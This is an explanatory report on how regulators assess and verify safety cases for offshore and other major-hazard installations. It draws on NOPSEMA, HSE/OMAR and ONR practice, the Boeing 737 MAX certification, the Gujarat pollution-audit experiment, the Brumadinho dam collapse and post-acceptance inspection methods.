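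A checker who wants to prevent the next accident has good reason to start where the risk is greatest. HSE's pilot focused on two or three dangerous events, and its leak-prevention guide gives priority to installations with known problems, such as ageing equipment. Targeting the greatest risks usually finds more faults than random sampling for the same effort, but it does not show how common faults are overall. Suppose a large platform has 100 valves, ten of them faulty, and six of the faulty ones are among the 20 oldest. Checking the 20 oldest would find six faults, while checking 20 at random would find two on average. But applying the 30% fault rate among the oldest valves to the whole platform would give an estimate of 30 faulty valves instead of ten.

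If the oldest 20 valves all pass, the checker knows that those 20 are sound. How reassuring that is about the other 80 depends on whether the checker was right to expect the worst faults among the oldest. The PCAOB's *AU Section 9350*, an older interpretation of its rules, does not count such a check as audit sampling if the auditor does not intend to extend the conclusion to the remaining items.

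The PCAOB had a similar difficulty with its own inspections. Whitehouse (2015) reported in *Compliance Week* that the board was considering whether to select some audits for inspection at random. Its chairman, James Doty, asked whether that might help the board judge how widespread deficiencies were.

An inspector on the platform can test every valve whose failure would be disastrous, test a random sample of the rest, and report the two results separately. Random selection also makes it harder for an operator to prepare only the valves it expects to be tested, as long as the inspector draws the sample on the day of the inspection.

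## Checking before acceptance

A regulator may decide on the safety case for a new installation while it is still in a construction yard. At that stage, the regulator can't time valves that aren't yet connected to pipes or check maintenance records from gas production that hasn't started. Regulators therefore rely heavily on the document, but they differ in how far they look beyond it and in whether they decide once or in stages.

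### How NOPSEMA assesses a case

Under NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), Australian assessors generally assume that the information in a safety case is correct, and judge whether it makes an adequate case. NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new case and 30 days to decide on a revised one.

Assessors review all of a new case in general terms and some parts in detail. They always look closely at whether the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, which controls it treats as critical, and how it involved the workforce. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, they normally also examine three or more topics in depth, at least two of which concern particular major accidents where possible. They choose these topics based on the results of earlier inspections and investigations, the level of risk, the uncertainty and any novel technology.

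On the gas platform, an assessor might choose to examine the fire fed by the pipeline. By reading carefully, the assessor could find that the fire calculations assume the gas stops after 20 seconds although the performance standard allows 30, or that the case sets no limit on leakage. Reading would not show that one of the valves takes 40 seconds to close. Assuming that the facts are correct lets assessors concentrate on the reasoning, but they can then accept a false statement that is made confidently.

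NOPSEMA also limits its requests for further written information, normally to two on a new case, with at least 30 days for each reply, and one on a revision. If the case is still inadequate, NOPSEMA prefers to refuse it rather than ask more questions or attach conditions. Before refusing, it gives the operator a chance to change the case and resubmit it, usually within 180 days. These limits are strict, but they stop the regulator from gradually writing the case itself, and an operator that needs repeated help to describe its own controls may not understand them well.

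NOPSEMA can require a validation, which is a written statement by an independent validator that the facility's design, construction and installation include measures to protect the people on it and are consistent with the operator's safety analysis. NOPSEMA agrees the scope with the operator before the safety case is submitted, and checks that the validator meets its criteria. If it has not received a satisfactory validation within 60 days of finishing its assessment, it will ordinarily reject the case. A validator might recalculate whether the shut-down valves can close against the full pressure of the pipeline, but can't establish how well the crew will maintain them in five years' time.

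### Whether HSE still accepts cases without verification

HSE's guidance on the 2005 regulations excluded verification from the acceptance decision. According to HSE's 2020 review of how those regulations had worked, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117)*, they still apply only to internal waters such as estuaries, where nobody currently produces oil or gas. The 2015 regulations, which cover all current operators, kept the earlier requirements and added others from a European directive.

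The body that makes the decision is now called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR). It is a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator, and HSE says its own way of regulating the industry has not changed. OMAR's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the timetable for a production installation.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The operator submits the case through an online portal, and OMAR assigns staff to it. |
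| 2–15 | OMAR makes an initial review, and can return a case that has little prospect of acceptance. |
| 16–170 | Specialists read the parts assigned to them and raise issues, which the operator answers. |
| 85–120 | The assessment manager takes stock and considers whether the decision needs more time. |
| 171–175 | The assessment manager recommends a decision. |
| 176–180 | The decision maker accepts or rejects the case. |
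| After 180 | The operator revises the case to include its clarifications and the issues it has resolved. |

For mobile drilling rigs and other non-production installations, the whole process takes 90 days. None of the steps is a visit to the installation, so the old guidance still seems to describe the formal assessment correctly, though OMAR's procedure does not repeat its wording.

The last step, which is easy to overlook, is to check the final safety case against the operator's correspondence with the assessors. An operator may win acceptance partly through answers it gave in that correspondence, and it adds them to the case only afterwards. If it leaves one out, the duty to conform to the case may not cover that answer.

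HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists 16 specialist templates and guides, on subjects from diving to well engineering. HSE encourages operators to fill in the templates themselves, because this has led to faster assessments and better submissions. But operators can also see from the templates what the assessor will look for, so complete answers may show only that somebody followed the template.

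Physical checks take place before production starts, but mostly outside the assessment. According to HSE, the operator's verification scheme for a new fixed installation must take effect before the design is complete. Independent specialists can therefore examine safety-critical elements during construction. OMAR's inspection teams also help assess the sections on management and verification, and they may already know how an existing operator works.

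HSE can influence the design itself even earlier. The 2005 regulations required the operator of a planned production installation to send HSE a design notification early enough to take account of its comments. HSE considers the notification but, according to *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, does not formally assess or accept it. The operator does not have to agree with the comments, but if it ignores a serious one, HSE may later find the operational safety case unacceptable, by which time the change will cost far more. HSE also has guidance to help inspectors recognise early when a design team is not following best practice, so that they can intervene.

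This early involvement may explain some of the checking before acceptance that Wilkinson described. However, his account also predates the 2005 regulations, which HSE designed partly to reduce the effort it put into cases at that stage.

### Why HSE moved staff from reading to inspection

HSE explained in January 2004 that it wanted to move "a significant proportion" of its assessment resources to inspection and verification, where it expected them to do more for safety. Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to submit an updated case every three years. HSE later estimated that a typical production installation would have submitted 16 cases over 25 years under those regulations, compared with six under the new ones. Of the ten submissions no longer required, six were three-yearly updates, three were for joint operations with other installations, and one was a separate case for the design.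 *UK safety reviewed* (2005), a report on the proposals in the trade magazine *Offshore*, predicted more inspection visits.

The 2020 review concluded that the change had worked. HSE had moved significant staff time to inspection, and the review argued that inspectors who spend more time on site help prevent a culture of "paper safety". Its evidence was a count of submissions and the opinions of people in the industry, which cannot show that accidents became less likely. In the surveys, 20 of 21 offshore companies and industry bodies, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that safety cases were the most effective way to manage major hazards. The one company that disagreed said its whole management system controlled the hazards, not a document "that few people read". These answers are about safety cases in general and do not compare reading them with inspecting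 sites.

Having skilled readers review the safety case still has a good argument behind it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is why the British and Australian systems put so much emphasis on a regulator's rigorous challenge to the document. He is right about one-sided reasoning, which a good reader can expose from the document alone, but a false statement about the plant is harder to catch that way.

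### Permission in stages

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can spread its checks across the stages of a project instead of doing them all before or after a single decision. *Safety cases* (2026), ONR's guide for its inspectors, states that an operator should have an adequate safety case for each stage before the next one begins. ONR can also set hold points, where the project has to stop until the regulator is satisfied.

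At the early design stage, the safety case is mostly a statement of intent. It identifies the main hazards and gives confidence that the operator could, in principle, build and run the plant safely. Before construction starts, the operator has to show that the detailed design meets its safety objectives. ONR wants to know by then that the building will perform its safety functions and that the layout does not rule out safe operation.

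Before operation, the evidence must come from the plant as built. Operators often divide commissioning into an inactive stage, when they test the plant without radioactive material, and an active stage, when they introduce it. They must show that every system important to safety works, confirm the operating limits, and check that earlier assumptions still hold. They must also list anything they cannot yet demonstrate and justify going ahead without that evidence.

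A regulator could treat the gas platform in the same way. It could settle the layout before fabrication began, then refuse to let gas into the pipeline until all 20 valves had closed within 30 seconds in a full-loop test. After some months of production, it could ask for the first maintenance records before allowing the operator to connect a second field.

Granting permission in stages also has weaknesses. ONR allows a project to proceed with unresolved issues if the operator justifies this and has a plan for resolving them, so problems can carry over from one stage to the next. The operator has spent more money by each stage, which makes it harder to refuse permission. ONR has seen operators make design decisions first and then "bolt on" an argument that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Staged permission also takes more of a regulator's time. In 2020 HSE counted 72 offshore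 companies that had moved to the 2015 rules, many of them running several installations. Stopping each new project three or four times would use up much of the staff time that HSE had moved to inspection.

In its 2026 guide, ONR adds one expectation, that operators disclose where they have used artificial intelligence to draft a safety case or carry out its analysis, and that they make sure the results are fit for purpose.

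### What early checks can change

Early checks matter mainly because the operator can still change the design cheaply. Once the platform was built, it was too late to move the export pipeline that ran beside the accommodation block. A reviewer who had objected to the original drawings might have got the pipeline moved for the cost of redrawing them.

The claims in a safety case become testable at different times. A new platform has no shift handovers to watch and no backlog of overdue repairs to examine. Its procedures may be excellent, but nobody can check whether the crew follows them until the crew starts work.

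| Claim about the gas platform | Earliest good evidence | What the operator can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline runs well away from the accommodation. | Layout drawings | The whole layout |
| The valves can close against full pipeline pressure. | Design calculations and the maker's tests | The choice of valve |
| Each valve closes within 30 seconds of the alarm signal. | A full-loop test after installation, before gas arrives | Settings and components, or the valve itself at some cost |
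| The crew tests each valve every six months. | Maintenance records after a year or so | Staffing, training and procedures |

It makes sense to check each claim as soon as good evidence exists, and to put the most effort before acceptance into whatever will be hardest to change later, such as layout. Maintenance routines are easier to change, so they need less effort at this stage. Relying on the document is much harder to justify for an existing installation, because all four kinds of evidence are already available. HSE's shift towards inspection works well for claims about maintenance and behaviour but badly for claims about layout, where its early comments on the design matter more.

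Building many copies of one design also justifies much heavier checking before approval. Wilkinson points out that even similar-looking production platforms are usually unique in their design and equipment, so a mistake in one safety case may affect only one platform. An aircraft manufacturer builds hundreds or thousands of aircraft to a single approved design, and repeats any mistake in all of them.

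### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Aviation regulators certify designs instead of accepting safety cases, but a manufacturer's system safety assessments serve much the same purpose.

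Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The software lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. As first designed, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees.

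In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A high angle of attack alone could now activate MCAS, which read that angle from one sensor at a time. If the pilots interrupted it with their trim switches, it could start again five seconds later.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general gave both figures in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), and found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known. FAA engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

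In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries similarly found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents as MCAS changed. None of the documents Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and information about it was so scattered among different groups that people had difficulty seeing what it could do.

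Comparing the software about to enter service with the safety assessment was the simplest check that would have caught the change. A reviewer would have listed the numbers the assessment depended on, looked up the current value of each, and found 2.5 degrees where the FAA's documents had 0.6. This needed no new flight test, since people elsewhere in the FAA already knew about the change. The right time for the check was after Boeing had settled the design and before the FAA certified it, which corresponds to ONR's check of the plant as built.

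Correcting the number would not have been enough to make the aircraft safe, because Boeing could have done that without changing its rating of the hazard. It had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. On the accident flights, the same failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

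A full-loop simulator test was therefore necessary as a second check. The tester would feed in a false sensor reading, let every warning sound, and see how ordinary airline pilots coped. Even with the earlier, weaker version of MCAS, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

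The hazard assessment depended on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so any change to that limit should automatically have reopened the assessment. A reviewer would therefore not have needed hindsight to pick the limit out from the thousands of figures that describe an airliner.

### Questions to answer before acceptance

A reviewer should be able to answer these questions before recommending acceptance:

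- Which safety-critical elements already exist and have passed a test, and which are still drawings or promises? For each promise, the reviewer needs a date and the name of whoever will check it.
- Do the numbers in the hazard analysis match the latest design, including its software? The operator should supply a list of every change since it completed the analysis.
- Who, apart from the operator, has confirmed the facts that matter most, and what did they actually examine?
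- What happens if a critical sensor gives a false reading? A test should begin with the false reading and include every alarm that it would set off.
- What do people have to do in an emergency, and how quickly? Somebody should have watched ordinary crew members try it, without telling them in advance what would go wrong.
- Which safer designs did the operator reject, and is it still early enough to adopt one?
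- Does anyone else in the regulator's own organisation know something that contradicts the case? Inspectors and test staff should see the claims in their own field before the decision.
- Has the operator written into the case everything that it told the assessors?
- Which claims can nobody test until the installation is running? These should go to the inspectors as a list for their first visit.

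## Independent verifiers and who pays them

On a British offshore installation, an independent verifier checks the safety-critical elements. The verifier is a competent person or firm, separate from those who did the work. Regulators rely on verifiers because their own staff cannot always be on site or master every system. Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues note in *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers* that the British industry has 320 fixed installations and 7,800 wells, and that the cranes, fire pumps and gas detectors on even a single platform call for different specialists. But the operator chooses and pays the verifier, so a verifier with unwelcome findings may worry about losing the contract.

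### How the British scheme works

Britain introduced compulsory certification in 1971, after the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank in the southern North Sea. The Department of Energy, then the regulator, appointed six certifying authorities and audited their work. Each operator chose one of the six and paid it to assess whether its installation was fit for purpose. According to Potter and Holroyd, one floating rig still operated without equipment to detect cracks that ran right through its critical structural members, although its designers had advised the operator about the equipment.

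Verification schemes replaced the certificates from 30 June 1996, with a two-year transition period, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1997). The operator, not the regulator, then became responsible for ensuring that the verifier was competent. By 2017 four firms, all former certifying authorities, did most of the work on operating installations.

On the gas platform, a scheme under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* would run like this:

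1. The operator lists its safety-critical elements and invites the verifier to comment. If the verifier thinks that the list leaves out a valve, the operator must record that reservation even if it disagrees.
2. The operator sets a performance standard for each element, such as the 30-second limit for the valves.
3. The verifier draws up a written scheme of examination, or the operator does so in consultation with the verifier. The operator must again record any reservations.
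4. The verifier examines the elements and the documents about them, looks at work in progress, and tests equipment where appropriate. For a valve, this might mean reading the design calculations and witnessing a timed closure.
5. The verifier reports what it examined, what it found and what the operator should put right. It also reports any failure by the operator to follow the scheme. The operator must take appropriate action and keep a note of it.
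6. HSE inspects the scheme. Its inspectors may visit the verifier as well as the operator, and they look at the quality of the findings and at how the operator dealt with them.

The operator still runs the six-monthly tests itself. Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) calls the operator's own checks "assurance" and has the verifier check that process. Step Change in Safety brings together employers, workers and the regulator.

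The verifier sends its reports to the operator. The operator must tell the regulator about failures that need immediate action. After considering the verifier's comments, it must also state in its safety case that its critical equipment is suitable. Potter and Holroyd add that a formal letter of reservation from the verifier could count as a significant change, which would require the operator to resubmit the case. HSE may not hear about a less serious finding until an inspector asks.

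### What HSE found out about the scheme

HSE funded research report RR397, *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, to assess whether verification was better than certification. The researchers planned to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those Britain would have had if it had kept certification. They found too little cost data for a numerical comparison, and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes. Instead, they interviewed people involved in the scheme, then used the answers to make a subjective comparison and suggest improvements. Operators paid under both systems, so better data would not have shown who should pay the verifier.

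HSE reviewed safety equipment and its management between 2004 and 2007, and concluded that verification was not bringing the expected benefits. Richardson and Bowker, who report this in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, worked for the consultancy Atkins and saw some of the problems themselves. Some operators were still using their design standards unchanged during operation, in at least one case for several years. A design standard specifies how much water a fire pump must deliver, while an operating standard should specify how to confirm that it still delivers it. On some installations the verifier's tasks were not connected to the performance standards, so a verifier could complete every task without finding out whether the pump met its standard.

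*Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012), which HSE published after a further series of inspections between 2007 and 2010, describes the schemes that worked well. Senior managers in these schemes followed the verifier's findings, set dates for repairs and had a way to deal with disagreements. They also told the verifier about relevant changes to the installation and checked the competence of the team it sent.

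Nawaz and colleagues, several of whom work for the verification firm Lloyd's Register, still see common errors in written schemes and the same kinds of equipment in poor condition, including cranes and firefighting systems. They also find that operators rely partly on the verifier for their own assurance, and do not treat a finding as a failure of their own checks unless it is serious. They promote Lloyd's Register's software in the paper, so some caution is warranted, but much of their criticism applies to verifiers as well as their clients. They also acknowledge that British waters have had no major accident since safety cases began in 1992.

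None of this work measured whether verifiers soften their findings to keep clients happy. The best evidence on that comes from pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

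Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

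The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by returning unannounced, usually about ten days later, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

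Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings could be checked. Those auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 55.7% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. This pattern was clearest in the readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys.

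| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between auditors and back-checks in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check soot and dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so better firms joining the experiment cannot explain the improvement.

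Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). That estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit.

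The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments helped. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive. Two years was also too short to find out whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually start to collude.

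### What carries over to safety

British offshore operators choose and pay their verifiers much as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their auditors. The experiment shows how badly this arrangement can distort reports, and that the same auditors can report more honestly when their incentives change. It is not evidence that British verifiers falsify anything. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, competing on price with little supervision, whereas a few large firms with reputations to protect do most of Britain's verification. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but say that in the United States it has not kept reporting reliably accurate without regulation.

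An inspector could use one of the study's simplest checks, comparing the price of the work with its cost. If a verifier's fee does not cover the days offshore that the written scheme requires, either the verifier is losing money or somebody is skipping work.

Back-checks suit claims that a second person can check by measurement. A second verifier can time how long a valve takes to close, but the first test may have loosened a sticking valve, which would make an honest report look wrong. Reading the control system's log of the first closure would avoid this problem. Two good engineers may disagree on a matter of judgement, such as whether 30 seconds is the right limit for closing. Paying verifiers to agree with a second opinion on such questions would encourage them to guess what the other engineer will think.

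The effect on emissions is harder to carry over to offshore safety. Plants discharge pollution every day, so researchers could measure a change within two years, but major offshore accidents are too rare for that. A similar offshore trial would have to count faulty valves and pumps instead. It would also need a regulator that acted on the results, since the Gujarat plants probably cut their emissions because they expected penalties.

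### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. To keep the dam in operation, Vale, the mine's owner, needed a specialist firm to declare it stable twice a year. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had issued such a declaration four months before the collapse, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

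Brazilian authorities say that Vale had first hired Tractebel, part of the French energy group Engie, to certify the dam in September 2018, and that Tractebel's inspectors refused. Vale then went back to TÜV SÜD, which had signed off a more detailed audit in June, and TÜV SÜD certified the dam again, according to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*.

The dispute centres on the dam's safety factor, which compares its strength with the load on it. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Der Dammbruch von Brumadinho* reports that TÜV SÜD lowered the minimum it required until the measured value passed. The CIAEA inquiry found that the scientific article cited to support the lower minimum was not meant to set minimum safety factors. It also identified a conflict of interest in the way Vale contracted with TÜV SÜD. State prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD staff knew in May 2018 that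 the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) describes internal documents from that month, cited by the claimants in a German lawsuit, in which employees reportedly warned that the firm could lose contracts with Vale if it refused.

The German company TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that it had no part in issuing the declarations, that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them, that they complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems.

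A court has since barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new declarations in Brazil. Vale's former president became a defendant again in June 2026, accused of homicide and environmental crimes (Estado de Minas, *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre de Brumadinho*, 2026). In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The claimants' lawyers argue that Brazilian staff told a German engineer about their doubts before the firm certified the dam. On 2 December 2026, a Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with the German engineer (dpa-AFX, *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*). The Munich court will probably not rule before 2027. Munich's prosecutors have not yet charged anyone, according to the human rights organisation ECCHR (*Brumadinho-Dammbruch*).

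If the Brazilian authorities' account is right, one firm's refusal did not stop Vale, because Vale could take the same question to another firm. A rule requiring operators to report every refusal to the regulator would have exposed this at once. The official inspection in November is reassuring only if the inspectors examined the dam's stability themselves instead of relying on the declaration.

### Ways to protect independence

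| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator appoints the verifier | Operators shopping for a lenient firm | The firm may want other work from the same operator |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | Payment that depends on the result, and fees too low for the work | The verifier may keep the money and skip the work |
| Rotation | Overfamiliarity, and errors that one firm never notices | The next firm also wants to please, and has to learn the site |
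| Back-checks | Invented or careless results | Second opinions settle little on matters of judgement |
| Liability | Knowingly false certificates | Courts are slow, and fault is hard to prove |
| Publication | Hidden refusals and reservations | Operators may tell the verifier less |

Gujarat had a rotation rule, but its auditors still filed false reports, probably because an auditor known for leniency could always find another client. Liability alone also looks weak. Nearly eight years after the dam collapsed, the Munich court has not decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay, and a firm worried about losing a contract this year may not think that far ahead.

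Several of the remedies depend on each other. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could cancel out higher fees with secret payments if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would do little if lenient auditors still won the most work, and random appointment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit. There is also some evidence from credit rating that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the first probably had more business at stake.

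For British offshore verification, back-checks would be the easiest remedy to add, because operators could keep their present verifiers.

If someone re-tests a random 20% of a verifier's results, a verifier who fabricates ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one of those ten re-tested (1 − 0.8^10). With 5% re-tested, the chance is 40%. The re-test must also be able to show that the result is false, but even a modest programme would make repeated fabrication risky.

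### The case for a verifier the operator trusts

Many people in the industry would object that these remedies treat the verifier as a police officer, when operators learn more from a verifier they trust. In its 2012 guidance, HSE reports considerable benefits from building the verifier's work into the operator's own plans, which gives the verifier enough time and access to witness tests. Richardson and Bowker think verification works best when the operator, its maintenance contractors and the verifier work together to reduce the risk of a major accident.

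There are good reasons not to change verifiers every year. A verifier who has visited the gas platform for years may notice that a valve is closing more slowly than it used to, while a newcomer would see only that it passed the test. A technician may also tell a familiar verifier about a worry they would keep from a stranger who reports to the regulator. These reasons rest on experience, and nobody has tested them as Duflo and colleagues tested their reforms.

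Working closely together also has drawbacks. A verifier who helps to write a performance standard may later be reluctant to criticise it, and an operator that relies on the verifier's visits may do fewer checks of its own. A verifier may also rely on trust instead of doing the work, as QinetiQ did when it signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it.

A longer appointment that the operator cannot easily end would keep much of the benefit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Offshore, the regulator could approve a verifier for five years, to match the review cycle of the safety case. The fee would be fixed at the start, and the operator could not dismiss the verifier early without the regulator's consent. The verifier could discuss everyday findings privately with the operator, but would send refusals and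 unresolved reservations to the regulator. If the operator alone decided on renewal, the verifier would again be tempted to please it towards the end of the five years, so the regulator would need a say in renewal too.

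## Auditing a site after acceptance

Independent verifiers work for the operator, so a regulator that wants its own evidence has to send inspectors. Once a platform is producing gas, inspectors can check the claims about maintenance and behaviour that nobody could test in the construction yard. They see only a sample, though. Under *Inspections* (2024), a policy of the Australian regulator NOPSEMA, an inspection is not meant to establish the full extent of compliance, which remains the operator's job.

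### Choosing the site and the topics

NOPSEMA sets a minimum inspection frequency for each kind of facility. It inspects a crewed production platform at least once a year and a normally unattended one at least every two years. It also visits new platforms during commissioning. NOPSEMA adds further inspections where it sees more risk, for example after a change of operator, when experienced staff leave, or when equipment is running beyond its design life.

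In Britain, HSE also inspects hazardous installations and poor performers more often and in greater depth. Its 35 offshore inspection guides cover topics from well control to food hygiene, far too many for a team to examine in one visit. HSE's figures for 2024, summarised in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025), show that inspectors gave 477 topic scores in 125 planned inspections, about four per inspection. On the gas platform, a team might choose maintenance and the temporary refuge, the protected space where people gather in an emergency.

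### What notice costs and buys

OMAR, the partnership that includes HSE, fixes the dates of planned HSE inspections by the end of January each year. Where possible, it tells the operator at least a month before the visit, and it recommends sending a detailed agenda by then too. NOPSEMA also usually gives notice. Onshore, HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide for chemical works and other major-hazard sites, promises operators an inspection plan without "any surprises".

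Inspectors announce offshore visits partly because they depend on the operator for flights, beds and meals. According to NOPSEMA, notice also means the right managers are available and the operator can send documents ahead. Sending the agenda early gives safety representatives on every shift a chance to see it. An inspector who arrives unannounced might miss the representative with the most to say because that person is on leave.

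The drawback is that advance notice gives the operator time to prepare. In a month, a crew can free a stiff valve, finish overdue jobs and rehearse answers. It can't easily replace corroded pipework, or produce two years of genuine test results if nobody did the tests. Notice therefore most weakens evidence about things that can be fixed quickly. It is unclear how much better a typical platform looks after a month's warning.

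NOPSEMA sometimes inspects with little or no notice, such as after an incident or a worker's complaint. For routine visits, a regulator can announce the date without saying which valves it will test. Inspectors could also ask for a list of unfinished maintenance jobs on the day they give notice, and again when they arrive. If a crew that normally completes 40 safety-critical jobs a month has just completed 120, the inspectors are not seeing the platform in its usual state.

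### Reading, asking and testing

Inspectors start with the documents. HSE's draft *Offshore diving inspection guide* (2021) has them review the paperwork before the visit and test compliance during it. For the gas platform, they would read the safety case's commitments on the valves, the verifier's latest findings and the letter from the previous inspection.

NOPSEMA sends at least two inspectors. They hold an entry meeting to explain the scope and offer to meet the health and safety representatives. During the inspection they may ask workers to accompany them, answer questions or demonstrate how equipment works. Their policy is to ask for evidence and not rely on verbal assurance. If a supervisor tells them the crew tests every valve twice a year, they should ask for the last two results, then have the technician demonstrate the test.

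The 147 HSE letters that Jamieson and Yasinskiy analysed show why inspectors have to look beyond the documents. When a safety-critical element is faulty, a British operator may keep running under an operational risk assessment, which should set temporary precautions and a deadline for the repair. HSE found assessments whose deadline was based on how long the repair would take rather than how long the risk was tolerable, which an inspector can notice from the document. HSE also found that some operators had not put the precautions in place, which an inspector has to visit the site to check.

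The letters also describe crews who had developed their own rules and workarounds after changes to equipment or software. These are hard to find in records because the official procedure may look complete. An inspector is more likely to notice them by asking a technician to do the job.

Live tests usually come last. The operator's own staff should run them, since they know the plant and would have to operate it in an emergency.

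### From the exit meeting to the rating

Inspectors give their first findings before they leave. OMAR's inspectors give them to offshore managers and workforce representatives. If they find a breach that warrants a formal enforcement notice, they issue it promptly. NOPSEMA leaves a written "exit brief" so that the operator can start correcting problems before the report arrives.

OMAR allows four weeks after the offshore visit to send the operator a letter and six weeks for the full report. Elected safety representatives also receive the letter, which gives people who know the platform a chance to spot mistakes. The operator has 28 days to respond. NOPSEMA sends the operator a draft report to check for factual errors and aims to issue the final version within 40 days of the exit brief.

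HSE also scores each topic. Jamieson and Yasinskiy set out the scale, on which a higher score is worse:

| Score | Rating | Enforcement that HSE initially expects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exemplary | None |
| 20 | Fully compliant | None |
| 30 | Broadly compliant | Letter or verbal warning |
| 40 | Poor | Enforcement notice or letter |
| 50 | Very poor | Enforcement notice or letter |
| 60 | Unacceptable | Prosecution or enforcement notice |

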